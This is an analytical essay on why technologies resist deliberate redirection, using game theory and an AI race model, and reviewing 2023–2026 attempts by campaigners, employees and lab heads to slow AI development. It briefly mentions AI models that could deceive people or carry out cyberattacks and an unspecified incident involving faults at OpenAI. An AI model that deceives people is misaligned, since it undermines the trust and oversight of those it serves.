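# Why technology development resists deliberate redirection: will, mentality and momentum

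## What redirecting a technology means, and three explanations of why it is hard

A technological trajectory is the sequence of designs, capabilities and uses through which a technology develops. The bicycle's trajectory, for example, ran from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the chain-driven machine with air tyres that people still ride. Scholars have argued since at least Karl Marx about how far anyone chooses a technology's trajectory. The question also matters in practice because governments, campaigners and engineers often want a technology to develop differently but fail to change its course. Much of the present interest comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where an entire field of researchers is trying to make the technology safer than the market alone would.

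These failures have three main explanations. People who want the change may be unable to act together. They may share a way of thinking that keeps them from seeing the choice. Or so much may have been invested in the technology, and so much may depend on it, that changing it would be too expensive or disruptive.

### Five meanings of steering

People who talk about "steering" a technology can mean at least five things:

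1. Stopping it. People could build or deploy the technology and decide not to, which is called restraint.
2. Delaying it. The same technology arrives in the same form, only later.
3. Changing the order of arrival, so that one technology is ready before another.
4. Changing its design, so that it does its job in a different way or with different side effects.
5. Regulating its use. The technology exists, and rules limit who may use it and for what.

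Redirecting a technology means deliberately changing what people develop, the order in which they develop it, or the form it takes. Changing only the timing does not count, although a delay can become a redirection if someone uses the extra time to finish a protective technology first. Rules on how a technology is used are a borderline case. A speed limit does not change the car, but a limit on exhaust fumes forces manufacturers to build a different engine.

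Changing the order of arrival, usually called differential technological development, is the least familiar of the five. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, offered the seatbelt as perhaps the best example in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A seatbelt doesn't require a combustion engine, so inventors could have had it ready before cars spread, rather than decades later. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts how often anyone can carry it out. Somebody has to identify two technically viable paths, which is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably would make a fortune, and then foresee the consequences of each. The extra effort must also go into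 something that others would not have done anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about safety developed it, perhaps a few years early. But chatbots that ignore their users' wishes sell badly, and Dafoe suggests that without those researchers the market might have produced the method about two years later, though that figure is a guess. If it is right, their work on this method affected when it arrived more than it affected the direction of AI development.

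A technology's design can matter politically even when its main function stays the same. Dafoe mentions the straight boulevards of Paris, which planners laid out partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Winding streets would also have served as roads, but the balance of power between the crowd and the state would have been different.

### Will, mentality and momentum

Collective will is a shared wish to change course, combined with the ability to act on it together. According to the first explanation, people often have the wish but lack the ability. A company would slow down if its rivals did, but it loses customers if it slows down alone. If this explanation is right, a technology should change course fairly soon once everyone concerned agrees that it should and can rely on the others to keep the agreement. Without that reliance, even a unanimous wish would change nothing. It would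 count against this explanation if the parties made and kept a binding agreement to change course, yet the technology continued as before. It would also count against it if a single owner with full control wanted a change and still could not make it, since such an owner has nobody to coordinate with.

A mentality is a widely shared, mostly unexamined way of thinking that determines which choices about technology people notice. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes how such assumptions make some options unthinkable or seemingly unfeasible, so that a society never decides on them. If the mentality explanation is right, people will therefore not all agree tomorrow to change course. Any agreement they did reach would probably be about how to adapt to the technology. If they did come to see the choice and agreed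 to take it, mentality would provide no further reason for failure. It would be evidence against this explanation if a public openly debated an alternative for years, wanted it and did not get it. The explanation is hard to test because an unexamined assumption leaves few traces, and defenders of the explanation can read any silence as proof. Comparisons help, for instance between two countries with the same technology and similar interests but different habits of thought.

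Another explanation is technological momentum, the historian Thomas Hughes's term for a technical system's growing resistance to change as it gains investment, organisations, skills and people who depend on it. Even if everyone sincerely agreed tomorrow to change course, and the agreement was well enforced, the old system would still run for years while its equipment wore out and its workers retrained. The delay and the cost should be greater for older and larger systems. It would therefore count against momentum if a large, long-established system switched quickly and cheaply once people had agreed, or if a young technology with almost nothing invested in it proved just as hard to move. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe thinks that many claims that an alternative such as electric cars or wind power could have won early on with more investment are overstated, and that the path taken was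 often simply the more viable one. Where he is right, the alternative's own costs held it back, and accumulated investment explains little.

### A town that wants fewer cars

An invented town shows how the three explanations differ. Most of its 20,000 residents tell a pollster that they would like fewer cars on the streets, but five years later there are just as many.

Perhaps the trouble is collective will. Suppose 300 people ride a town's hourly bus. If it came every ten minutes, 4,000 would ride it, and the bus company needs only 2,500 to cover its costs. But a resident who sells her car today gets an hourly bus and the same traffic, so she keeps the car, and so does everybody else. A binding commitment from the council to run the frequent service for a year would solve this, because enough passengers would come to cover its costs.

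But perhaps nobody has ever proposed the frequent bus. Each year the council commissions a traffic study to forecast the number of cars and work out how many lanes they will need. Residents complain about traffic but, as with the weather, don't think anyone can change it. In a vote they would choose a bypass, because that is what comes to mind. A guarantee to the bus company would then be no use, since no one would think to ask for it. A day trip to a town with a car-free centre might help more.

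Momentum can keep a town dependent on cars even after its residents vote unanimously to get rid of them. Their houses are scattered over former farmland, the supermarket has moved to the ring road, and a developer has built flats on the old railway line. Dafoe uses American cities as his example of momentum because once people have built a spread-out city, a dense, walkable centre is hard to create. The town can still change, but it will need a great deal of money and perhaps thirty years.

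All three explanations can be true at once, and each obstacle can make the others worse. Scattered houses mean longer bus routes, so the company might need 6,000 passengers to break even, which is more than would ever ride, and a guarantee could no longer solve the problem. People who have driven all their lives find it harder to picture a town without cars. The traffic study leads to new lanes, which lead to houses still further out. A campaigner who removes one of the three obstacles may therefore see no change in the traffic, but that would not show that the diagnosis was wrong.

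### Technological determinism

All three explanations assume that technology could have taken another course. Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. According to the publisher's account of Smith's essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the modern debate was set off by Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. The same account reports that historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products, open to democratic control.

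Bruce Bimber, one of the contributors, separated three senses of the term. In the law-like sense, which he called "nomological", technology develops in a fixed way and society changes predictably in response, whatever people want. In the normative sense, technology escapes control because a society has come to judge it only by efficiency and profit. In the unintended-consequences sense, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw, so people don't control the result even where they chose freely at each step.

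Only the law-like sense contradicts the idea that people could have taken another course. The normative sense is close to the mentality explanation, and Dotson places Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner there, two critics of technology whom other scholars often label strict determinists. On his reading, they held that societies hand the decisions to innovators, experts and markets and then experience the outcome as fate, not that technology moves by itself. Dotson adds that the belief in autonomous technology reinforces itself, because citizens who hold it expect their government only to help them adapt, and under such a government technology really does set the course.

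Dafoe published his own typology in 2015 and reviewed its main types for 80,000 Hours. "Technological politics" is the claim that people build their political aims into things, as with the Paris boulevards. He also lists technological momentum, so it is both an explanation of failed redirection and a mild form of determinism that sets in as a system ages. Like Bimber, he includes unintended consequences. The last type is long-run patterns that no individual seems to have chosen, such as the steady rise in the speed of transport, which Dafoe attributes mainly to economic and military competition. The list is useful because it divides an all-or-nothing dispute into separate claims. Someone can accept that road layouts shape behaviour and that old systems resist change while denying that history has only one possible course.

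### Why close-up and long-run histories disagree

The main opposition to determinism comes from the social construction of technology, an approach that Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in 1984. Researchers using it identify the groups that had a stake in a technology and ask what problem each group thought the technology should solve. The best-known case is the air tyre, which some cyclists saw as a source of comfort and others as an ugly nuisance. When bicycles with air tyres began to win races, people came to see the tyre as a way to go faster and the argument died down, a settling that Pinch and Bijker call "closure". Before closure the bicycle could have developed in several ways, and the outcome looks necessary only in hindsight. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* concludes more generally that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application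 to use.

Winner objected in 1993 that the method covers the groups who took part in the argument but largely neglects people who had no voice in it and options that were never discussed. The objection is serious for anyone studying mentality, because those missing options are what they are trying to explain.

Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right, because they work at different scales. Researchers who study meetings, workshops and individual inventors tend to conclude that people's ideas and decisions were decisive. Those who study centuries and whole civilisations tend to find patterns that no decision explains. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares them to scientists studying water. One group shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown stones make waves. An eccentric reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first two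 groups would be wrong to dismiss him merely because he cannot yet explain how the Moon causes this.

The comparison is a good defence of asking large questions, but it does not show how much the large patterns determine. Most of Dafoe's examples are trends in quantities such as income, the speed of transport and the number of transistors on a chip. Different technologies can produce the same trend. Either railways or motorways could give a country a century of faster travel, so the trend does not show whether the invented town was bound to fill up with cars. A close study of the town's council does not show that the country could have done without powered transport, either. Van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, describes a position between the two camps, in which technology and society develop together and neither determines the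 other. He finds all three views in current arguments about AI.

The most direct challenge to will, mentality and momentum as explanations is the convergence claim that societies end up with roughly the same technologies whatever they decide. If this is true without qualification, the three explanations have nothing to explain, because better coordination, clearer thinking or an earlier start would have led to the same technologies. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) criticizes commentators who speak "straight-faced about ineluctable forces", and insists that human choices govern which technologies people develop and adopt. That is a fair complaint about rhetoric, but it leaves open whether different choices would together have produced a different result.

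How much people can redirect a technology depends on how closely societies converge. If every rich society ends up with powered vehicles, people can't stop them for good, but they can still have seatbelts ready first, build cleaner engines or keep cars out of a town centre. If societies also converge on the details of design and the order of development, people can influence only the date and the rules of use. This second claim needs far stronger evidence.

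## Collective will: why shared wishes fail to change the course

When a technology stays on a course that many people dislike, commentators often blame a lack of will. The phrase covers three situations. People may not want the change, or may want it less than what they would have to give up for it. They may share the wish but fail to coordinate, like the residents of the invented town who would have ridden a frequent bus but never got one. Or the people who want the change may have no power over the technology, while those with power are content with things as they are.

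Public worry about a technology doesn't show that people would make sacrifices to slow it down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so, and they might not accept more expensive services or a weaker army in exchange for slower AI. Even if they would, the poll doesn't show whether AI companies feel the same way.

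A serious offer of a binding agreement would better show which developers want to slow down. The agreement would require every developer of a technology to slow down, with inspections and fines for those who don't. Developers who had kept going only for fear of their rivals would sign, while those who didn't want to slow down would refuse. If they refused while the public pleaded with them to sign, the public's problem would be a lack of power. The test isn't perfect, since a developer might also refuse because it distrusts the inspectors or hopes for better terms. Employees have a degree of power somewhere between the public's and the developers'. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" from 1,386 staff of leading AI companies. These employees can argue, resign or go to the press, but they don't set their employers' release dates.

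### Enforcement or assurance

Coordination can fail for two reasons, and two simple games show why the remedies differ. In both games, two companies are developing the same technology. Each can either race or hold back by testing longer and releasing later. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
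| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both companies therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

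A company gains an extra 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so the penalty for racing must be above 1 to make restraint the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by restraining itself. A company that races against a racing rival gets minus 0.5, less than the 0 it would get by restraining itself. The expected penalty has to exceed 1, so if inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the fine has to be above 2. A government can collect such a fine from companies, but countries have no government above them and would have to punish one another, for instance by cutting off trade.

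Companies that interact repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. Suppose two companies each hold back until the other races, after which both race permanently. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one third. But if one company can win the race outright, there may be no later round to punish the winner in.

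The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a company that races while its rival restrains gets only 2, perhaps because a rushed product fails or because the company would suffer in any accident it caused. Each company gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a company that restrains alone gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, it can expect 3p from restraining and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraining is therefore better when p is above one half. At 60%, the company expects 1.8 from restraining and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from restraining and 1.4 from racing, so it races.

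In a Stag Hunt, each company has reason to do what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint can last without punishment, but so can a race. To end a race, each company needs assurance that the other will also hold back, which might come from inspections, published test results or a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same inspections would achieve nothing unless a penalty followed.

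The more companies there are, the harder it is to assure each one that the others will hold back. Suppose one company racing is enough to spoil the result for everyone else, and each company has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. A company with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival will hold back. With four rivals, its confidence that all of them will hold back drops to 66%, and with nine it drops to 39%, so it would do better to race even though almost every company is trustworthy.

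### How dangerous the race has to be

Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents the case for the Prisoner's Dilemma. An actor that accelerates while competitors hold back may capture the entire market, and one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, treats capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This could happen if racing is not always the best choice, as when the winner expects to share in the disaster and so gains little by coming first.

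*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Against a safe rival, unsafe play earns 2.4 points and safe play earns 1. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe play earns 2 and safe play earns 0.6. Game theorists would call a single round of this game a Deadlock. Both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so they have no reason to want an agreement on safety.

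*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a race between companies. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Unsafe choices build up a risk that the company loses everything it has earned at the end, including the prize for winning.

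Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − r) each, where r is the risk of losing everything. Both are therefore better off safe once r is above about 13%. These totals include half of a 100-point prize for each player. If a player who finishes ahead takes the whole prize, someone who is always unsafe against a rival who is always safe can expect 121.6 × (1 − r), which is more than 59 until r reaches about 51%. If the players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk is between 13% and 51%. Between 51% and about 92% it is a Stag Hunt, because a player whose rival is safe does better by staying safe too, but a safe player facing an unsafe one still gets almost nothing. Above 92%, being safe is better whatever the rival does.

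The exact percentages are specific to this game, but they suggest that people who argue about whether AI developers need enforcement or assurance may be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Developers also act on their own estimates of the risk. A company that puts the risk at 5% doesn't want to slow down, even if its rivals do too. A company that puts it at 60% would gladly slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same, but it has good reason not to trust a rival that puts the risk at 5%.

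### A model of the race

In these games a developer is either careful or not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, let each team decide how many corners to cut. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
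- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.
- e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so a team doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

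Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is d × s × e/µ. It also has an expected loss of d/n, because its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and at that point the teams stop lowering safety. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

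The calculation also shows why a race with more teams is more dangerous. Each team gains as much from cutting corners as before but risks less by doing so, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own unsafe AI.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability, n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them. More capable teams are therefore more careful. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower by more than that gap. The leader sets its own safety level at the gap divided by e, which is low enough to make overtaking not worth the risk. With e at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead works at a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance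 of causing a disaster.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
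| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race riskier. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk than a team that knows nothing. A higher µ always reduces the risk, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

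There are exceptions. When µ and e are both 0.5, the risk for two teams falls from 78% if each knows only its own capability to 67% if all capabilities are public. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams lower the risk slightly. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, it falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

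In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That has probably changed. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, now seem to let people predict years ahead how capable models will be. If so, developers are no longer in the safest of the three information cases, the one in which nobody knows their own capabilities.

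Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust to reduce the risk. Keeping capabilities secret would often reduce it too, but secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires. They think people can do little about µ, since the technology largely determines it, though research could favour approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, which would be a full redirection of the technology's development.

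In the model, no team can drop out, the race happens only once, and every team judges the risk correctly. Real teams may underestimate the risk and cut more corners than the formulas predict. Safety also always slows a team down in the model, but training on human feedback made chatbots both safer and easier to sell. For these reasons, the percentages are not a forecast for AI. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. The recent experiment supports part of the reasoning behind it, since players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

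### How competition selects technologies

So far every developer has looked ahead and calculated. Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, also works for groups that do nothing of the kind. He wanted to explain how history could show such regular long-run patterns if people choose their technologies freely. The theory runs as follows:

1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to adopt it, ignore it or use it only for decoration.
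2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger in war.
3. That group puts pressure on the others, by underselling them, buying up resources or threatening to attack.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or they lose their resources to groups that have it.
5. In the end every surviving group has the technology, and it looks as if the technology had chosen for them.

Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The theory therefore doesn't assume that technology has aims of its own. It also explains why agreement among most groups may not be enough to change course, since a single group outside it can pressure all the rest.

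Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it for roughly 250 years. By his account, the regime brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them to stop making guns, until the Japanese had lost the skill. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore and promised to return with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice and lived by it for about two centuries, but could do so only until a stronger power interfered. The sea also helped protect Japan; Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that a country on the steppes of Asia would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner.

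Most cases are less clear, because people react to competition before it reaches them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft engineers testing wings in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane and waiting for each to crash. Governments and companies likewise imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and adopt a technology without having been attacked or undercut. This makes the theory hard to test because, as Dafoe admits, an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could equally explain the behaviour, which would make it a case of mentality.

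Competitive selection fails or slows greatly where competition is weak. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he adds that the fear of losing ground to an adversary can still drive reform at home. An effective treaty can also stop the selection if it covers every group strong enough to put pressure on the others and ensures that cheating brings no advantage, as some arms-control agreements have tried to do. And some technologies confer too little advantage for competition to matter. A town can close its centre to cars, for example, without risking conquest. Where one of these conditions holds, people have real freedom to choose, and a failure to redirect the technology needs another explanation.

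*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, offers better evidence than a single country's history because it covers how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, over almost 200 years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, which Milner and Solstad take as a sign of stronger competition. They also found that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and that governments promoted new technologies when they worried about rising competition. They explain that new technology usually threatens an existing business, whose owners lobby against it. A government tends to give in to these owners when it feels safe, but is more likely to overrule them when it fears its neighbours.

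This supports the claim that rivalry pushes states to adopt technologies, and that the push weakens when competition does, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of Dafoe's theory. Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries took up technologies that mostly came from abroad, so their results don't show that competition determines what people invent, or that countries which refuse a technology eventually disappear. Domestic politics also affects adoption, even under competition. Milner and Solstad cite earlier research by Comin and Hobijn, who estimated that the effect of lobbies accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

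The argument can also become circular. If the only sign that a technology conferred an advantage is that the groups using it survived, the theory can explain any outcome. To help someone redirect a technology, the theory has to identify the advantage in advance. That is fairly easy for a steam-powered warship but much harder for a particular design of AI model, because a safer version may drive customers away or attract them.

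### Who is "we"?

People who call for collective will often write that "we" should develop a technology differently. Critics reply that no such "we" exists. A few companies and states make the decisions, and the problem is that most people have no influence over them. Suppose two companies get 3 each if both race and 2 each if both restrain themselves, while the public loses 10 if they race. Restraint would be far better overall, but the companies have no reason to agree to it because they already have the outcome they prefer. The public has no move in the game and would first need one, such as a law, a lawsuit or a boycott.

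*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews three books on the history of technology and power and finds in all of them a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Chesterman thinks the most important divide may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or North and South. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index counted in 2022. In 2021 the American government gave 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic AI research, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone. States are also unequal. Seven rich countries belong to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred belong to none.

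These figures show who does the research and who takes part in the discussions, but they don't quite show that governments are powerless. Chesterman reports that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. These governments have the power to pass laws but hesitate because others might not follow, which is another coordination failure, this time between states. He also notes the counterargument that some authoritarian governments use AI companies to strengthen their own power. The objection is strongest for people who can't vote where the companies operate and whose markets are too small to matter to those companies.

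Concentration also has an advantage, because a few actors can reach an agreement more easily than many. The company in the earlier example could not rely on restraint from nine rivals who each hold back 90% of the time, but it could with four. In the race model, too, Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Dafoe believes that at decisive moments in history a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people present. This is partly why he moved from an independent research centre to Google DeepMind, where he can advise the people who decide. He has a stake in being right about that, but the point doesn't depend on his case, since a campaigner has a better chance of persuading ten people than ten million.

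Having few actors makes redirection easier only if they want the change and are not bitter enemies. In the race model with all capabilities public and µ at 2, two teams with full enmity run a 42% risk of disaster, almost as much as five teams with half the enmity. A small group that can easily agree to slow down can just as easily agree to keep out competitors, raise prices or resist regulation. If the powerful don't want the change, concentration makes it easier for them to refuse.

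## Attempts to slow or redirect AI by agreement, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners, employees and company heads tried several times to slow AI development or make it safer by agreement. These attempts test the collective-will explanation, because they give some idea of who wanted a slower pace, what they would give up for it and whether they had the power to achieve it.

### The 2023 pause letter

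In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but that work on the most ambitious systems continued. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the newspaper he had not expected it to stop the companies. He said tech executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

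Tegmark sees this as a coordination failure, but at least one company head did not want the pause. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He thinks researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from those of 2023, which were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

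Amodei wrote this three years later, and he has an interest in defending his decision to carry on. But if other executives thought as he did, a guarantee that every rival would stop would not have persuaded them to pause either. The letter is therefore weak evidence about coordination. Most of its signatories had no say over what the companies trained, and some of the people who did have a say saw no reason to pause.

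Unless researchers had used the six months to finish safeguards, the pause would only have delayed the next models. Amodei doubted that they could finish the safeguards in that time.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic also set rules for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outstripped Anthropic's ability to follow its own safety procedures. The policy was a modest form of redirection, since it required safeguards to be ready before more capable models were.

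Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and promised more transparency about its decisions. Its stated reason for the change, in PC Gamer's summary, was that stopping is pointless while everybody else is "blazing ahead". Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

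People who had followed the policy closely disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders regard the commitment as broken, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

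OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had written a similar condition into its 2025 safety framework. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When companies have clauses like these, one careless competitor can free them all from their commitments.

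One would expect an unenforced promise to end this way in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Anthropic may simply have valued its place in the market more than the pause. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a rule that also bound its rivals, and no such rule existed in February 2026.

### The employees' letter

That summer, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. The first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow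 AI*.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi stresses that the employees who signed the letter wanted mechanisms for future coordination, and he supports the request on those terms. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter had no direct effect on the timing or direction of AI development.

The statement may still have helped provide the assurance that companies need in a Stag Hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed it because it helps create "common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. A public list of names does this better than private conversations. The list included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who have far more influence at work than most signatories. But they signed as individuals, and their employers made no commitments.

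The American government could already restrict access to a finished model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models and divide the release into restricted tiers after officials judged that the model had similar capabilities. These measures changed who could use the models and when, and they needed no agreement between the companies. They did not settle how a government would control the pace of building the next models.

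### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' answers

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because a recent incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a more capable system with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought researchers would now have a use for extra time, unlike in 2023, because they can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He wrote that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

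His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

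Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the need for pacing and also promised to admit evaluators. Musk, by then the head of rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

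Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The headline overstates what they committed to. Altman and Amodei had agreed to let inspectors in, which might be enough if each lab prefers to slow down when the others do (a Stag Hunt), but not if each gains by racing ahead whatever the others do (a Prisoner's Dilemma). The labs had not agreed on a penalty or on how much to slow down.

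### Washington and Beijing

Only a government could make such a slowdown compulsory, and Donald Trump declined to do so. Alberto quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News reported him saying on 26 September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

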